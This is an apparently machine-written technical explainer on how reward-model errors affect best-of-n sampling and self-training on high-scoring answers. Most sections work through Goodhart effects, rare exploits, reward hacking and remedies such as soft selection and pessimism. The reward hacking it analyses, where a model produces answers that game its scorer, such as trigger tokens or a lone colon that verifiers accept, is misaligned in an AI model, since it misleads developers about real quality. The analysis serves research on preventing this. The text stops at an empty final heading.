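# Training on high-reward samples or picking the best of n: when each amplifies errors in the reward model

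## The two methods and the ways a reward model can be wrong

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers use reward models because a single training run can produce millions of answers, and human raters have time to judge only a small share of them. The number is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the number should measure, which nobody observes directly for most answers.

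A developer can combine a language model and a reward model in two simple ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers to a user's question and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. In reward-weighted self-training, the model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the high-scoring ones so that it produces more like them. Both methods depend on the reward model's scores, so errors in the scores affect both, though in different ways. Both can lead to over-optimisation, which means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall.

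### Where the scores come from

Most reward models are themselves language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these techniques, describes the usual construction. The developer adds a small final layer that outputs one number, then trains the whole model on comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Training adjusts the scores r(A) and r(B) until they predict the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

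P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't show whether a 0.7 on one prompt means a better answer than a 0.6 on another.

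They also leave out the annotator's reasons. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator chose the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. A reward model trained on that pair can learn to reward any of these features, and only other pairs can separate them.

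For some tasks a developer can check answers with a verifier instead of asking for preferences. A verifier returns pass or fail, so for the two methods it is a reward model with only two possible scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers into those that compare the final answer with an answer key, those that run a program against tests or pass a proof to a proof checker, and language models that judge the answer against a reference. Their verdicts can be wrong, though researchers have often treated them as exact. A checker that matches strings, for example, may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". One audit in the survey tested four configurations of widely used maths verifiers on rewrites of the reference answer that were mathematically identical to it. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the configurations.

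### One prompt, four scored answers

Suppose the base model (the model before any selection or training on the reward) gives four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. These scores come from a worked example by Lambert.

Best-of-n sampling with n = 4 returns the answer that scored 0.7 and discards the other three. The base model doesn't change, so for every new prompt it has to write four answers again, and the reward model has to score them. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use their extra computation for related techniques.

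Self-training begins with the same four scored answers. In its simplest form, the developer keeps the 0.7 answer, stores it with its prompt, does the same for thousands of other prompts, and fine-tunes the model on the stored pairs by ordinary next-token prediction. The fine-tuned model can then answer a user with one sample and no reward model.

The developer can also keep all four answers and give each a weight of exp(r/β), where a smaller β makes differences in score matter more. With β = 1, the four answers receive about 32%, 22%, 26% and 20% of the weight, which is close to training on all of them equally. With β = 0.1, the shares are about 86%, 2%, 12% and less than 1%. As β approaches zero, this method approaches keeping only the top answer. One cycle of sampling, scoring and fine-tuning is called a round, and developers often run several.

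A verifier might score four answers 1, 0, 1 and 0. Best-of-n then returns either of the two accepted answers, since their scores are tied, while self-training usually keeps both.

Self-training, unlike best-of-n, lets the developer select the highest-scoring answers in the whole collection instead of the top answer to each prompt. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four answers each, this rule selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, where the best score is only 0.6. The rule compares scores between prompts, but Bradley-Terry training does not determine how scores compare across prompts. A reward model could therefore rank the answers to every prompt perfectly, and the rule could still drop good training data from prompts where the scores happen to be low. The weights exp(r/β) have the same weakness unless the developer rescales them within each prompt.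 This error cannot occur in best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

### The family and its names

Self-training on rewarded outputs is older than today's language models. Peters and Schaal published reward-weighted regression, the source of the exponential weights, in 2007. STaR ("self-taught reasoner", 2022) fine-tunes a model on the solutions it wrote that reach the right answer. Similar methods from 2023 include RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), ReST (reinforced self-training), its pass-or-fail variant ReST-EM, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning for mathematics. They differ in how they filter and in what happens between rounds. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a form that RAFT and ReST share. The model samples several answers per prompt, each answer gets a weight computed from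 the rewards (zero if it fails the filter), and training raises the weighted likelihood of the answers.

Papers use the names of these methods inconsistently. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and using a test to decide which draws to keep, which describes both methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n sampling. Lambert uses it for fine-tuning on the top answers and treats best-of-n as a closely related method. Tajwar and colleagues list "Best-of-N" among methods of fine-tuning. Readers can reliably tell which method a paper means by checking whether the model's weights change.

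### Random errors, systematic errors and exploits

An error is random if it is unrelated to any feature of the answer. Among good answers, a random error is as likely in a long answer as in a short one, or in a plain one as in an ornate one. "Random" here means that the errors follow no pattern across answers. It doesn't mean that the score changes between readings, since a fixed reward model will usually give the same text the same score.

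A systematic error favours the same feature across many prompts. Answer length is the standard example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) examined models tuned by reinforcement learning against a reward model and found that most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the downstream gains. The paper traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned from the comparison data to associate length with preference.

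Reward models can no longer be assumed to favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five reward models scored a correct answer to a grade-school maths problem above an incorrect one. The test used correct answers of ordinary length (171 words on average) and padded versions of the same answers (477 words). A reward model free of length bias would do equally well on both. An older model did no better than chance at ordinary lengths but chose the padded correct answers at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, favoured shorter answers and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports further biases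 in current reward models, including preferences for agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

An exploit is a rare kind of answer that scores very high and is bad. An ordinary bias, such as a length bias, shifts most scores a little, whereas an exploit may be absent from every answer the developer has looked at. Lambert mentions repeated rare tokens that raise the score through some accident of the reward model's training. Some language models that act as verifiers approve an answer that consists of a single colon. In results that Gupta and Joshi collect, Llama-3-70B as the judge wrongly accepted such symbols and empty opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for the most resistant of the four judges that they list. Developers can learn little about exploits from average accuracy on ordinary answers, because those answers seldom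 contain the trigger.

A verifier that gives pass-or-fail scores can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a bad answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a good answer that it rejects. Either can be random or systematic. Checkers that apply fixed rules to maths answers lean towards false negatives. In one study in the same survey, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and a far smaller share on general science questions. Verifiers built from language models lean towards false positives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that they were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to game once a model trained against them. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to which verifier will do less damage in training.

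The important measure for a selected answer is precision, the share of accepted answers that are good, which depends on the base model as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If half of the base model's answers to a prompt are good, 90% of the accepted answers are good. On a hard prompt where only 5% of the model's answers are good, that figure drops to about 32%. Precision falls because coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good answers, is lower. The arithmetic is the same whether the accepted answer goes to a user or into a training set.

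### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection on an imperfect measure, and both methods select in this way.

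Regressional Goodhart is the disappointment that follows from picking winners on a noisy score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional as players than they are as tall people. Gao and colleagues put this into a formula. Let the proxy reward be the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Then among answers whose proxy reward lies a given amount above average, the expected gain in true reward is that amount multiplied by

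Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the gain in score is real. This fraction never turns negative, so under these assumptions harder selection keeps raising the true reward, though by less than it raises the score. Random error of this kind makes selection less efficient but does not by itself produce over-optimisation.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches answers unlike those on which the proxy and true quality agreed, and the two no longer match. Gao and colleagues again use length as an example. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the comparison data. The reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores, however long they get, but at some length the extra text stops helping, and past that point a higher score can go with a worse answer. They expected this mechanism to account for most of the decline they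 saw in their own experiments.

The formula above assumes a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails make these failures more likely, and a reward model with exploits has a long tail. Liu and colleagues add that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on the regions where its error is large.

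### One prompt or every prompt

Best-of-n applies the reward model's errors to each prompt separately and leaves the base model unchanged, whereas self-training builds them into the weights that the model uses for every prompt. If the reward model favours long answers, best-of-n returns the longer ones among those the base model wrote, and replacing the reward model removes the bias. Fine-tuning on the same selections trains the model on thousands of these longer answers. It may then write at greater length even on prompts that the reward model never scored, and a further round of training would start from that more verbose model.

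Best-of-n does not always amplify reward model errors less than fine-tuning does. Random errors put bad answers into the training set, but those answers have little in common, so fine-tuning may average out much of the damage, whereas a best-of-n user receives the bad answer itself. A rare exploit might also supply only a handful of examples in a large training set, too few to teach the model much in one round, while best-of-n with a large n searches for it again on every question. These expectations are based only on how the methods work, and experiments could overturn them.

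Researchers comparing the two methods usually use KL divergence to measure how far each has moved from the base model. For each answer the new system gives, they work out how many times more probable it is under the new system than under the base model, then average the logarithms of those ratios. The result, in nats, is zero if the two give every answer with the same probability. If the new system always returned one answer that the base model gives a quarter of the time, the divergence would be log 4, or about 1.4 nats. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it still has a KL divergence because selection changes which answers come out, and this divergence can be calculated from n. Methods with equal KL divergence can still put different pressure on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and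 they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

Much of the experimental literature, including their experiment, compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning and leaves out self-training. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing fresh answers from the changing model and lowers the probability of answers that score below average. Self-training, in the form that Tajwar and colleagues analyse, makes many updates on one batch of answers and only raises the likelihood of those it keeps. They found that fresh sampling and lowering the probability of poor answers generally helped a model reach high-reward answers, because both shift probability faster. That should also make a model find an exploit sooner, so a collapse after hundreds of reinforcement-learning steps does not show that one round of self-training would end the same way. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO, a common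 reinforcement-learning algorithm, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Fine-tuning on accepted answers does the same. Reinforcement-learning results are therefore a better guide to which errors can harm self-training than to how quickly they do so.

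## What the mathematics says about picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling leaves the base model unchanged, so its effect on a prompt depends only on n and on how the base model's answers and their scores are distributed. One can therefore calculate how the true reward changes as n grows under each kind of error in the reward model. Depending on the error, the true reward keeps rising, levels off, or rises and then falls.

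### How strongly best-of-n selects

Let F(s) be the share of the base model's answers to a prompt that score s or less. The highest score among n independent answers is at most s only if all n answers score s or less, which happens with probability F(s)^n.

The calculation is easier with percentiles than with raw scores. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale, while the best of n has the probability density

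n × u^(n−1)

Its average percentile is n/(n+1), or 0.89 for n = 8 and 0.998 for n = 512.

The density is also the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. Answers near the bottom become much rarer, and those at the very top become n times as likely, which is the largest possible increase. Best-of-8 therefore never returns an answer more than eight times as often as the base model does.

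KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 5.24 nats for n = 512.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. It is close to exact when the n answers are unlikely to include repeats, as with long free-form text. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats) for any n, but the formula gives 5.24 nats at n = 512.

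The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. Best-of-512 moves 5.24 nats from the base model whether the scores are perfect or worthless, so we can't tell from the KL divergence alone whether the answers have improved.

### Random error makes the score too optimistic

In the regressional case of Goodhart's law, the proxy reward is the true reward X plus an independent error Z. If X and Z are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

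The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the answer picked by best-of-8 has an average proxy reward of 2.01. True reward and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that, and the average true reward is 1.01. With n = 512, the proxy reward averages 4.30 and the true reward 2.15.

The gap between the two grows with n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

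The true reward keeps rising with n, but slowly. Reaching a true reward of 1.42 would take eight answers with a perfect reward model, but takes about 28 with the noisy one.

This result doesn't require independence. If the true and proxy rewards are jointly normal and positively correlated, the true reward still rises with every increase in n. It can rise and then fall only if its relation to the proxy reward changes somewhere along the range of proxy rewards.

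### Rare exploits

An exploit produces such a change. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the base model's answers to a prompt is an exploit, and that it outscores every ordinary answer. Best-of-n then returns an exploit whenever it draws one, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.999^n

This is about 0.8% for n = 8 and 40% for n = 512. Someone who read 200 of the base model's answers to that prompt would have an 82% chance of seeing no exploit.

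Adding the exploit to the normal example produces over-optimisation. If the exploit has a true reward of −3, three standard deviations below the average answer, the average true reward of the returned answer is 0.97 at n = 8, peaks at about 1.37 near n = 60 and drops to 0.09 at n = 512. At that point best-of-n is hardly better than a single random answer, even though the proxy reward has risen throughout.

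The rate of 1 in 1,000 stays fixed here because the base model doesn't change, whereas several rounds of self-training could raise it.

### Heavy-tailed error

Large errors can also occur without a separate kind of answer if the error Z has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when such errors cancel the benefit of selection.

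The result depends on the most likely cause of a very high score. If errors are normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score usually comes from both a good answer and an error in its favour. With heavy-tailed errors, a single huge error is the more likely cause, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

Their theorem assumes that X and Z are independent and that X has a finite average. The distribution of Z must be subexponential: the sum of two draws exceeds a very high value about twice as often as one draw does, because a single huge draw nearly always accounts for the sum. Lognormal and power-law distributions qualify. High true rewards must also be sufficiently rarer than large errors, so that for some p greater than 1,

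t^p × P(X > t) / P(Z > t) → 0 as t grows

Under these conditions, the average true reward of the answers that score above t returns to the base model's average as t grows.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a contrasting result for light tails. If P(Z > t + 1) / P(Z > t) tends to zero, as it does for normal errors, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward above the threshold grows without limit.

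Both theorems concern answers that score above a threshold, but they also apply to best-of-n. Given the second-highest score in the batch, the winner is a random draw from the base model's answers that score above it. The second-highest score therefore acts as the threshold, and it rises as n grows.

If the reward model's error is independent of the true reward, best-of-n does at least as well on average as a single sample, however heavy the error's tail, because a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above a given threshold. Heavy-tailed independent error can eliminate the gain from the extra samples, but the average true reward falls below the base model's only if errors raise the scores of bad answers more than those of good ones, as happens when answers exploit the reward model.

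Light-tailed errors can also cancel the gain if they depend on the answer's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all others exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, because answers good enough to get those scores without error are even rarer. As the minimum score for selection rises, the average true reward returns to that of the base model.

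The same researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token strings that this reward model would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so best-of-n would never draw it. These tests point to light tails in the scores, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors have light tails too. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless measured a fall in true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between error and quality.

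### Pass-or-fail verifiers

Let p be the share of the base model's answers to a prompt that are good, t the share of good answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of bad answers that it accepts. By Bayes' rule, the precision of an accepted answer is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The formula doesn't contain n. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be good.

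On the hard prompt from the earlier example (p = 5%, t = 90%, f = 10%), best-of-n returns a good answer 5% of the time with one sample and 23% of the time with eight. With 32 or more samples, the true reward levels off, and the rate of good answers stays at 32%, which is the precision.

On such a prompt, reducing false positives raises the ceiling much more than reducing false negatives. Accepting every good answer would raise precision only from 32% to 34%, whereas halving the false-positive rate to 5% would raise it to 49%. If wrong answers to a prompt look more convincing than right ones, f can exceed t, and selection then lowers accuracy.

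More sampling can also do harm when the system is allowed to give no answer. If the base model can't solve a problem at all, every accepted answer is wrong. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer is 10% for one sample and 57% for eight.

Pass-or-fail scores do limit the damage from rare exploits, because an exploit can only tie with the good answers. If the verifier accepts half of the base model's answers, and 1 in 1,000 of all its answers is an exploit, then exploits make up about 0.2% of the accepted answers. Best-of-n therefore returns an exploit at most about 0.2% of the time, however large n is. In the earlier example, where the exploit outscored every other answer, best-of-n returned it 40% of the time at n = 512.

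### The worst case for a given average error

Developers seldom know how a reward model's errors are distributed. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how much best-of-n can lose when only the average size of the errors is known. The paper measures that size by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's answers to the prompt.

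The mathematical results compare best-of-n with a better method of answering the same prompt. A coefficient C measures how far that method is from the base model. It is the average, over the better method's answers, of each answer's probability under that method divided by its probability under the base model. C is large when the base model has poor coverage of those answers. For example, if the better method gives only the base model's correct answers, in their original proportions, and the base model is correct one time in ten, then C is 10.

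With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the comparison by at most about

C/n + √(n × ε²)

The coverage term, C/n, shrinks as n grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The error term, √(n × ε²), grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. The mean squared error among the returned answers can therefore reach n × ε², and their average error can reach the square root of that.

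If C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001 (a typical error of 0.01), both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 1,000, the coverage term falls to 0.01, but the error term rises to 0.32.

Huang and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that for any n there are cases where best-of-n loses about as much as the error term allows. In a simple example, all of the reward model's error falls on answers that the base model writes, on average, once in every n samples. These answers are too rare to add much to ε², but a batch of n answers contains at least one of them about 63% of the time.

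The theorem means that a low mean squared error can't rule out a large loss. It doesn't imply that picking the best of n with any reward model will eventually lower the true reward as n grows, because the construction changes with n. In the normal example, the true reward never falls.

In best-of-n, n has to be large enough to find a good answer but small enough to avoid the rare answers that the reward model badly misjudges. With the best choice of n, the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's typical error, whereas the lowest loss that any method could guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε. If the typical error became eight times smaller, the worst-case loss for best-of-n would become only four times smaller.

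Best-of-n does better when each answer is either right or wrong. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of drawing no correct answer in n samples is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially in n instead of as 1/n. A fairly small n is enough to find a correct answer, and with a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes close to the best possible guarantee.

### When the true reward turns

If we know how true reward varies with proxy reward, we can calculate the expected true reward of best-of-n for any n. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy reward. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the average of r(u) weighted by n × u^(n−1), and this weight shifts towards the top percentile as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether r(u) slopes up or down at the lowest and highest percentiles.

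| Regime | Slope of r(u) at the lowest scores | Slope of r(u) at the highest scores | True reward as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Up | Up | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Down | Down | Falls throughout |

The normal example belongs to the first regime. The second arises when a reward model ranks most answers well but ranks its highest-scoring ones badly. The third would require a reward model that ranks ordinary answers backwards but still gives outstanding ones the highest scores. In practice n can't be less than 1, so if r(u) peaks at a low enough percentile, the true reward falls from the first extra sample, even though r(u) rises at the lowest percentiles.

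Their main theorem, that the true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point, is too strong to hold for every bounded true reward. A counterexample is r(u) = u − u^10 + 0.5 × u^100, for which the true reward of best-of-n is 0.41 at n = 1, rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 near n = 55 and then climbs back towards 0.5. It turns twice because r(u) turns twice. The theorem holds when r(u) rises throughout, falls throughout or has a single turning point, and the four regimes then cover every case.

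This limits what a developer can learn from a test that stops at a moderate n. A curve that has risen up to n = 64 may still fall at larger n, and one that has begun to fall will keep falling only if r(u) doesn't bend again above that range. For very large n, the curve depends only on the true quality of the highest-scoring answers.

### Softer selection and tuning

One remedy is to favor high scores less strongly. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 this is the same as taking a single sample, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Exponentially weighted self-training uses the same weights, with 1/β in place of λ.

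Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, convert the scores to percentiles and show that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−λ)) )

The expression inside the logarithm also limits how many times likelier any answer can become, and it never exceeds exp(λ), however large n is. With λ = 2, no answer can become more than 7.4 times likelier. An exploit that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the base model's answers can therefore make up at most 0.74% of the returned answers, compared with 40% under ordinary best-of-512.

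The same limit applies to excellent answers. With λ = 2 and a very large n, the returned answer has an average percentile of 0.66, well below the 0.89 of ordinary best-of-8. Softening is therefore a poor choice if the reward model is accurate. Aminian and colleagues found, in both theory and experiments, that it helps most when the reward model is poor. The reason is that their measure of error equals the mean squared error at λ = 0 and approaches the square of the largest error as λ grows, so sharper selection depends more on the reward model's worst mistakes.

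Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reached a similar conclusion in an exactly solvable model. A linear regression stands in for the language model, and a second linear rule, which may differ from the truth, scores its predictions. When the scoring rule is close to the truth, prediction error falls steadily as the number of samples grows. When it is far off, error is lowest at a finite number of samples and, for a fixed number of samples, at a particular degree of softness. Sharper selection also narrows the range of scoring rules for which more samples always help. They also observed a best number of samples and a best softness in language models when a second model scored answers to grade-school maths problems.

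Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing n or λ. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, and finds the value at which a small increase would no longer change the true reward.

The first test used 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. The proxy reward equalled the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where the relation was reversed. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. The second test used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger gold reward model, and in some runs a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In runs where the true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen n or λ kept it at its peak. In runs where the small reward model conflicted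 with the gold one throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means not using the reward model.

HedgeTune needs some true rewards, which the reward model was meant to replace. This may be acceptable, since the developer only has to collect them once and can use a slower, more expensive judge. But the algorithm looks for a point where the curve is flat, which can be a minimum or one of several peaks. A developer can avoid this problem by using the same labelled answers to calculate the true reward for every n of interest, then choosing the n with the highest reward.

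### Distrusting unusual answers

Huang and colleagues designed a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that controls how cautiously it selects an answer separately from n, the number of answers sampled. It sets a threshold from the scores in the batch, gives no weight to answers below it, and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. It then uses rejection sampling to return an answer with approximately these probabilities. A separate parameter caps how much likelier any answer can become, so the developer can increase n without weakening the cap. With the right parameter, the method achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee up to a constant, and that guarantee doesn't deteriorate as n grows.

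One experiment compared ordinary best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, using 8,192 answers per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the second weakest, best-of-n gained 4.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 5.6%. With the two strongest, best-of-n did as well or slightly better, gaining 12.1% and 13.1% while InferenceTimePessimism gained 12.0% and 12.4%.

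The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers chose its best parameter but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 samples. A smaller n would have reduced best-of-n's loss with the weakest reward model. The researchers attribute the close results elsewhere to the task, in which answers were either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case. The difference might be larger on tasks where the reasoning is also graded.

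Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their alternative, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base model. It then subtracts a penalty from each answer's score in proportion to the network's prediction error, since a large error means the answer is probably unlike those on which the scores are reliable.

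They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 answers per problem. The network had been trained only on answers to problems from the GSM8K training set, so MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) tested it on unfamiliar material. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
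|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K it also raised the peak, which tuning n alone could not have done. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, however, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty could reduce the harm from a bad reward model without making its scores useful.

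One example suggests that part of the gain comes from format. The reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers to a maths problem was a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first. Typical answers follow the format, so the penalty favours answers that do. The penalty would protect less against errors that the base model makes often, because answers containing them look typical.

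### Many prompts and partial answers

Most of these results describe a single prompt, but developers usually choose one n for all prompts and judge it by an average. That average can rise while answers to some prompts get much worse. Suppose that the normal example describes 90% of prompts, and that on the other 10% one answer in 20 is an exploit with a true reward of −3. Going from n = 8 to n = 512 raises the overall average true reward from 0.87 to 1.64, but lowers the average on the affected prompts from −0.34 to −3. A developer who tuned n on the overall average would choose 512 over 8.

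The theory also assumes that the reward model scores each answer once, after the language model has finished writing it. Some systems score partial solutions and continue only the promising ones, so an early scoring mistake can remove a good solution before it is complete. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, proved that this kind of search can remain efficient if the reward model's error at each step stays below a limit that is inversely proportional to the number of steps. A reward model that is accurate enough to rank short solutions may therefore be too inaccurate to guide the search for long ones.

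## What the mathematics says about training on selected samples

Suppose first that fine-tuning achieves perfect imitation, meaning that the trained model gives each answer to a prompt exactly as often as that answer appears in an unlimited supply of training data. Then one round of training on best-of-n answers yields a model whose single answers have the same distribution as best-of-n answers from the base model. The KL divergence, average true reward and share of exploits are therefore the same, but the user waits for one sample instead of n.

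A second round changes this, because the developer can then select among answers that are themselves the product of selection.

### Several rounds of best-of-n

Let u again be an answer's percentile among the base model's scores. After one round of training on best-of-n answers, the share of the model's answers at or below percentile u is u^n. The best of n answers from this new model falls at or below u only if all n do, which has probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). After k rounds the share is u^(n^k), the same as for best-of-n^k sampling from the base model. This identity holds if each round samples from the latest model and the reward model stays fixed. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) built a training method on it in *BOND*.

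Three rounds of best-of-8 are therefore equivalent to best-of-512, although the developer draws only 24 answers per prompt. The table shows this for the earlier example, in which 1 in 1,000 of the base model's answers is an exploit with a true reward of −3.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent n | Share of exploits | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.97 |
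| 2 | 64 | 6% | 1.37 |
| 3 | 512 | 40% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 98% | −2.91 |

The proxy reward rises in every round. The model is better after two rounds than after one, and at that point there is little reason to expect that two more rounds would ruin it.

With 10,000 prompts, the first training set would contain about 80 exploits, the second about 620 and the third about 4,000. A developer who read 100 answers from the first set would have a 45% chance of seeing no exploit, compared with about 0.2% for the second set. As repeated rounds make an exploit common, it also becomes easy to find, provided that someone reads the selected answers between rounds.

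The compounding comes from sampling the latest model. If the developer instead draws every round's answers from the base model, each training set has the best-of-n distribution, and under perfect imitation the model stays at best-of-n however many rounds follow. Restarting the weights doesn't have this effect by itself. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restarted a code model from the base model's weights each round but collected the new answers from the previous round's model, so selection could still build up.

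Applying best-of-m at inference to a model trained with k rounds of best-of-n is equivalent to applying best-of-(m × n^k) to the base model. In the example, adding best-of-4 after three rounds of best-of-8 is equivalent to best-of-2,048 and raises the share of exploits from 40% to 87%.

That calculation uses the same reward model for training and inference. Suppose the developer picks the final answer with a different reward model that ranks the exploit below every ordinary answer. Best-of-4 then returns an exploit only if all four answers are exploits, which happens 2.6% of the time. The benefit depends on the two reward models having different exploits.

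### Several rounds of exponential weights

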